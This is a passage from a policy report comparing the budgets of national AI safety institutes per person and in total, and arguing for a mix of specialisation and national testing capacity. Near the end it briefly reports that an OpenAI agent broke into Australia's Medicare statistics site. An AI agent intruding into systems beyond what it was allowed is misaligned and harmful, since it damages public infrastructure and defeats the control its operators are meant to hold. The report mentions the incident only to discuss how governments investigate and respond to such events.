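| US | US$10 million | A$14.3 million | 342 million | A$0.04 |
| Singapore | S$10 million | A$11 million | 6.1 million | A$1.80 |
| Canada | C$10 million | A$10–11 million | 41.5 million | A$0.24–0.27 |
| Australia | A$7.5 million | A$7.5 million | 28 million | A$0.27 |

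Britain has by far the largest total budget and Australia has the smallest. Per person, Singapore moves from third to first, Australia rises to roughly Canada's level, and the United States falls from second to last. Britain spends about 15 times as much as Australia in total but only six times as much per person.

Singapore's first place is doubtful, because if half of the Digital Trust Centre's money went to its other work, Singapore's institute would cost about 90 cents per person, well below Britain's. The October 2026 Budget also widened Britain's lead. HM Treasury's *Chancellor unveils Britain’s ambitious plan for AI* (2026) announced an additional £120 million for the British institute but did not specify over how many years. If spread over the same four years as the earlier settlement, the money would raise the institute's budget to £90 million a year, which is A$2.50 per person and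 23 times Australia's total budget.

Japan's rank depends almost entirely on which year's budget is counted. The ¥380 million from its 2024–25 supplementary budget was worth about A$3.6 million, or three cents per person. The ¥8.8 billion from the next supplementary budget is worth about A$83 million, or 67 cents per person, at the exchange rate Japan's Cabinet Office used. That would put Japan second in total funding and third per person.

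Spending per person is a fair measure of how much a country contributes for its size, but total spending matters more for what its institute can do, because testing a model for cyber skills costs the same whether six million people benefit or 340 million. The annual budgets of the Singaporean, Canadian and Australian institutes together come to about a quarter of the British institute's. Weatherall notes that OpenAI alone spent US$19 billion on research and development in 2025, more than 230 times the British institute's planned annual budget.

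### Why the totals are not fully comparable

The institutes of Japan, France and Australia rely partly on experts who are paid by other public bodies. An institute that borrows many of its staff will therefore look cheaper than one that hires them, even if both do the same amount of work.

Research grants can make a budget overstate an institute's in-house capacity. Much of Canada's money is for outside researchers rather than government testers. Australia's founding budget has no grants programme, so the two institutes' in-house teams could be closer in size than their total budgets are. The AI Security Institute lists more than £15 million for grants separately from its £66 million of annual funding, and does not explain whether the two overlap.

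Britain also lists its access to public supercomputers separately, and companies provide some other computing power. According to the UK government, Amazon Web Services offered up to £5 million in cloud credits to researchers in the Alignment Project. Related work may also have its own budget. HM Treasury announced that Britain is spending £100 million on a new AI Biosecurity Lab, with up to £200 million in model credits from OpenAI and Anthropic. A smaller country might give some of that work to its safety institute.

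Actual spending may differ from the amounts announced. DSIT warned that its plans were only a guide, partly because it could move funds between years or away from projects that were doing badly. Averages also don't show changes over time, such as the fall in Australia's funding after 2026–27.

Prices are lower in India, so its budget buys more than its value in pounds suggests. Any adjustment for this should be modest, because specialists in frontier models can work abroad and computing power costs much the same everywhere.

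None of these problems could plausibly explain a 15-fold gap between Britain and Australia, but they could easily reverse the order of Canada, Singapore and Australia, so the ranking of those three is unreliable.

### The case for specialising

Most institutes' budgets are too small for them to do everything well. In 2024 CSIS argued that members of the Network could achieve economies of scale by dividing up roles and avoiding duplicate research. A good simulated computer network for cyber tests, for example, takes a lot of work to build but is easy to share, so sharing one would be a better use of money than having ten institutes each build a poor one.

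Specialising also lets a small institute offer something the large ones need. The best example is the Network's ten-language exercise, which required people who knew each language and its culture. Britain could not have gained that knowledge by hiring more engineers in London.

Institutes can also share work by pooling money. Tech.eu's *UK’s AISI launches coalition to protect against advanced AI* (2025) lists Canada's institute and CIFAR among the Alignment Project's partners, along with Anthropic, Amazon Web Services and the charity Schmidt Sciences. The fund offers up to £1 million per project. Canada can support research through it without setting up its own programme to choose and manage the grants.

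Larger countries also have to choose which areas to concentrate on. Mike Dixon, a Liberal Democrat member of the House of Lords, compared Britain's technology spending with the roughly £500 billion that leading companies were spending on AI in a year. Computer Weekly reports that he asked whether Britain would concentrate on areas where it had an advantage or "continue to try and lead on all of those areas". Dixon was talking about technology policy as a whole, but an institute with £60 million a year has to make the same choice.

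A commentary on the website hey.paris says Australia must decide whether it is building "a research organisation or a policy shop", and fund the institute accordingly. The government has so far avoided that choice and wants some of each. The institute's work on groups of interacting agents could become a speciality. Testing every frontier model would be a bad use of A$7.5 million if Britain were already doing it and would reliably share the results.

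### The case for national capacity

The weak point of specialisation is that institutes must rely on one another's work, and no member of the Network has promised to provide its share. Members share software and methods freely, but they have no general arrangement for warning one another about dangerous unreleased models. In September 2026 even Britain temporarily lost access to some new American models, so a country relying on British tests of them would have been cut off too. In November the Prime Minister's Office announced Burnham's offer to share the British institute's expertise with other countries. This should help them learn, but Britain can't guarantee them access to models when it doesn't control that access itself.

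CSIS was interested in dividing up the work, but it also argued that governments need their own capacity for research, testing and guidance. Elizabeth Kelly, then director of the US institute, told CSIS that these three activities should reinforce one another. Someone who has tested a model is better placed to write guidance on testing and to notice when another institute's report omits something important. The Japanese Cabinet Office's complaints about an institute that produced only guides support this.

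Some duplication is also useful. In the Network's first trial, the three institutes found faults in their methods because they had repeated one another's work. They discovered, for example, that Singapore's software was giving the model too low a score, which nobody would have noticed if Singapore had left the testing to Britain and the United States.

A government also needs its own people when something goes wrong at home. After the OpenAI agent broke into the Medicare statistics site, Australia had to work out what had happened on its own systems and how to respond. Foreign institutes could advise, but they had no duty to investigate and might not have been allowed to see the evidence.

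More staff would help South Korea's six evaluators examine open-weight models and companies' safety reports, but would not give them a right to see unreleased models. A country that builds a full testing team to become independent may still depend on a few American developers for access.

The cases therefore suggest that institutes should specialise in most research and tool-building, but that every country that can afford it should have some testing capacity of its own. At a minimum, it needs people who can repeat another institute's test on an open-weight model, question a developer's safety report and investigate an incident. It does not need a separate team for every danger, though six evaluators are probably too few.

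Enforcement raises the minimum technical expertise a government needs. An institute that only gives advice can pass on a British finding and explain how confident it is, but a regulator that fines a company has to show its evidence. The company's lawyers will ask how the testers got their result, and a confidential summary from London would be little use. The AI Office can appoint outside experts to fill gaps in its own team, and Australia's planned regulator could do the same, but someone in the government still has to understand the tests well enough to defend them.
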